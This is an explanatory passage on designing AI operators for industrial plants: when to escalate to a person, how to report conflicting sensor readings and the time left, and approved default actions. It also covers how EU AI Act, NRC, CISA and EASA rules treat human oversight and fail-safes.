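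Equipment can also fail to carry out a correct command from the protective system. One simulated fault limits the hydrogen vent to 20 percent of its normal opening, so the vent can't open fully when the protective system commands it to. Real plants therefore need separate equipment, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure without any command, as well as separate sensors.

Some autonomous vehicles have a backup driving mode instead of an automatic shutdown. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* describes one design that switches to motion sensors alone when the cameras fail. The paper adds that such designs typically assume the vehicle detects the failure immediately. If the camera system produces a clear but wrong picture, the vehicle may never switch to the backup.

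### Calling a person

An AI operator should call a person when the readings conflict in a way it can't resolve, when the best action is beyond its authority, or when no permitted action would help. In the four *OperAItor* scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single action available to the agent kept the plant within its limits, so the right move was to call someone at once. A person would have had 9 to 13 minutes from the first fault until the plant stopped.

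Hildebrandt argues that people need to be able to tell an observation from an inference, a recommendation and a command. A message that the pressure is low mixes an observation with an inference. For the reactor, a better report would contain

- the conflict: the pressure sensor shows 2.0 bar, but the vent is nearly closed and gas is still flowing through it normally
- the possible explanations: the sensor reads low, or the vent position is wrong
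- the options, including what each would do if the AI's preferred explanation is false
- the time left, and what the AI will do if nobody answers

Each value should also carry the time of the measurement, so that the person doesn't mistake an old reading for a current one.

The time left is calculated from sensor readings, so a sensor error can distort it. *OperAItor* estimates it by dividing the distance to the limit by the current rate of change. If the display shows 2.0 bar and the pressure is rising by 0.1 bar a minute, the 4.0 bar limit seems to be 20 minutes away. But if the sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, the real pressure is 3.2 bar and only 8 minutes are left. The AI should report both times and plan for the shorter one.

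Waiting for an answer makes sense only if

time for the person to answer + time for the action to work < time left

If the action needs 3 minutes to work and there may be only 8 left, the AI can wait up to 5 minutes. After that it needs a default action that someone has approved in advance, which here could be lowering the pressure target to 2.5 bar. If the sensor is right, the plant runs at a permitted pressure and loses a little efficiency at most. If the sensor reads low, the real pressure settles at about 3.7 bar, still below the limit. The AI can take this step immediately and call the person while the change takes effect.

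In *Governing the Transition to Action*, Hildebrandt describes a system for simulated air traffic control with four levels of response: inform, recommend, recommend urgently, and act once the controller confirms. The system chooses a level based on how serious the situation is, how much time remains, whether the action is reversible, who has authority and how confident the system is. It never acts alone, because the controller is legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

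That limit is reasonable when a controller is always at the desk. At an unstaffed pumping station at night, there may be nobody to confirm anything. In that case, the AI must not treat silence as approval, since the person may not have seen the message. If the AI has no approved default, it should hand control to the protective system while there is still time for a safe shutdown. For equipment with no safe state, the owner has to keep someone available or decide in advance which risk the AI should take.

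### Binding rules and official advice

The EU AI Act is binding, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. These rules cover AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants aren't on that list, though an AI system in one could be high-risk if it is part of a product that other EU safety laws regulate.

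The rules were due to take effect for critical infrastructure on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives both new dates in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

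Once the rules apply, the European Commission's *Article 14* will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Designers of an AI operator will also have to consider the equipment it runs, because stopping the software that runs a cooling pump is safe only if something else keeps the pump running.

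The duty concerning automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The experiments with students support this concern, because ordering them to check every instruction didn't reduce the number of events they missed. Inspectors will also need a way to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reported that standards bodies were still developing one.

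Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would include a sensor that reads low. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this, but it doesn't require a validator to have its own sensor.

Binding rules for US nuclear plants are older and don't mention AI. The NRC allows only licensed operators and supervised trainees to handle a reactor's controls. Other equipment that can affect the reactor's power may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. An AI system can't hold such a license, so a plant that wanted an AI operator would probably need the NRC either to approve it as part of the automatic equipment or to change the rules. The NRC's design criteria also require control and protection systems to be separate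 enough that a failure in the control system leaves adequate protection in place.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI in industrial control in December 2025 with Australia's cybersecurity agency and partners in several other countries. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* recommends that owners keep a person in the decision loop, build in fail-safe mechanisms, and plan for the AI to fail without disrupting critical operations. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants. Owners are not legally required to follow the guidance, though safety laws still apply to their plants.

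The AI Act leaves most requirements for aviation to the EU's separate aviation rules. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The guidance isn't binding by itself, but a manufacturer still needs EASA to approve the design before putting an AI pilot into an airliner.
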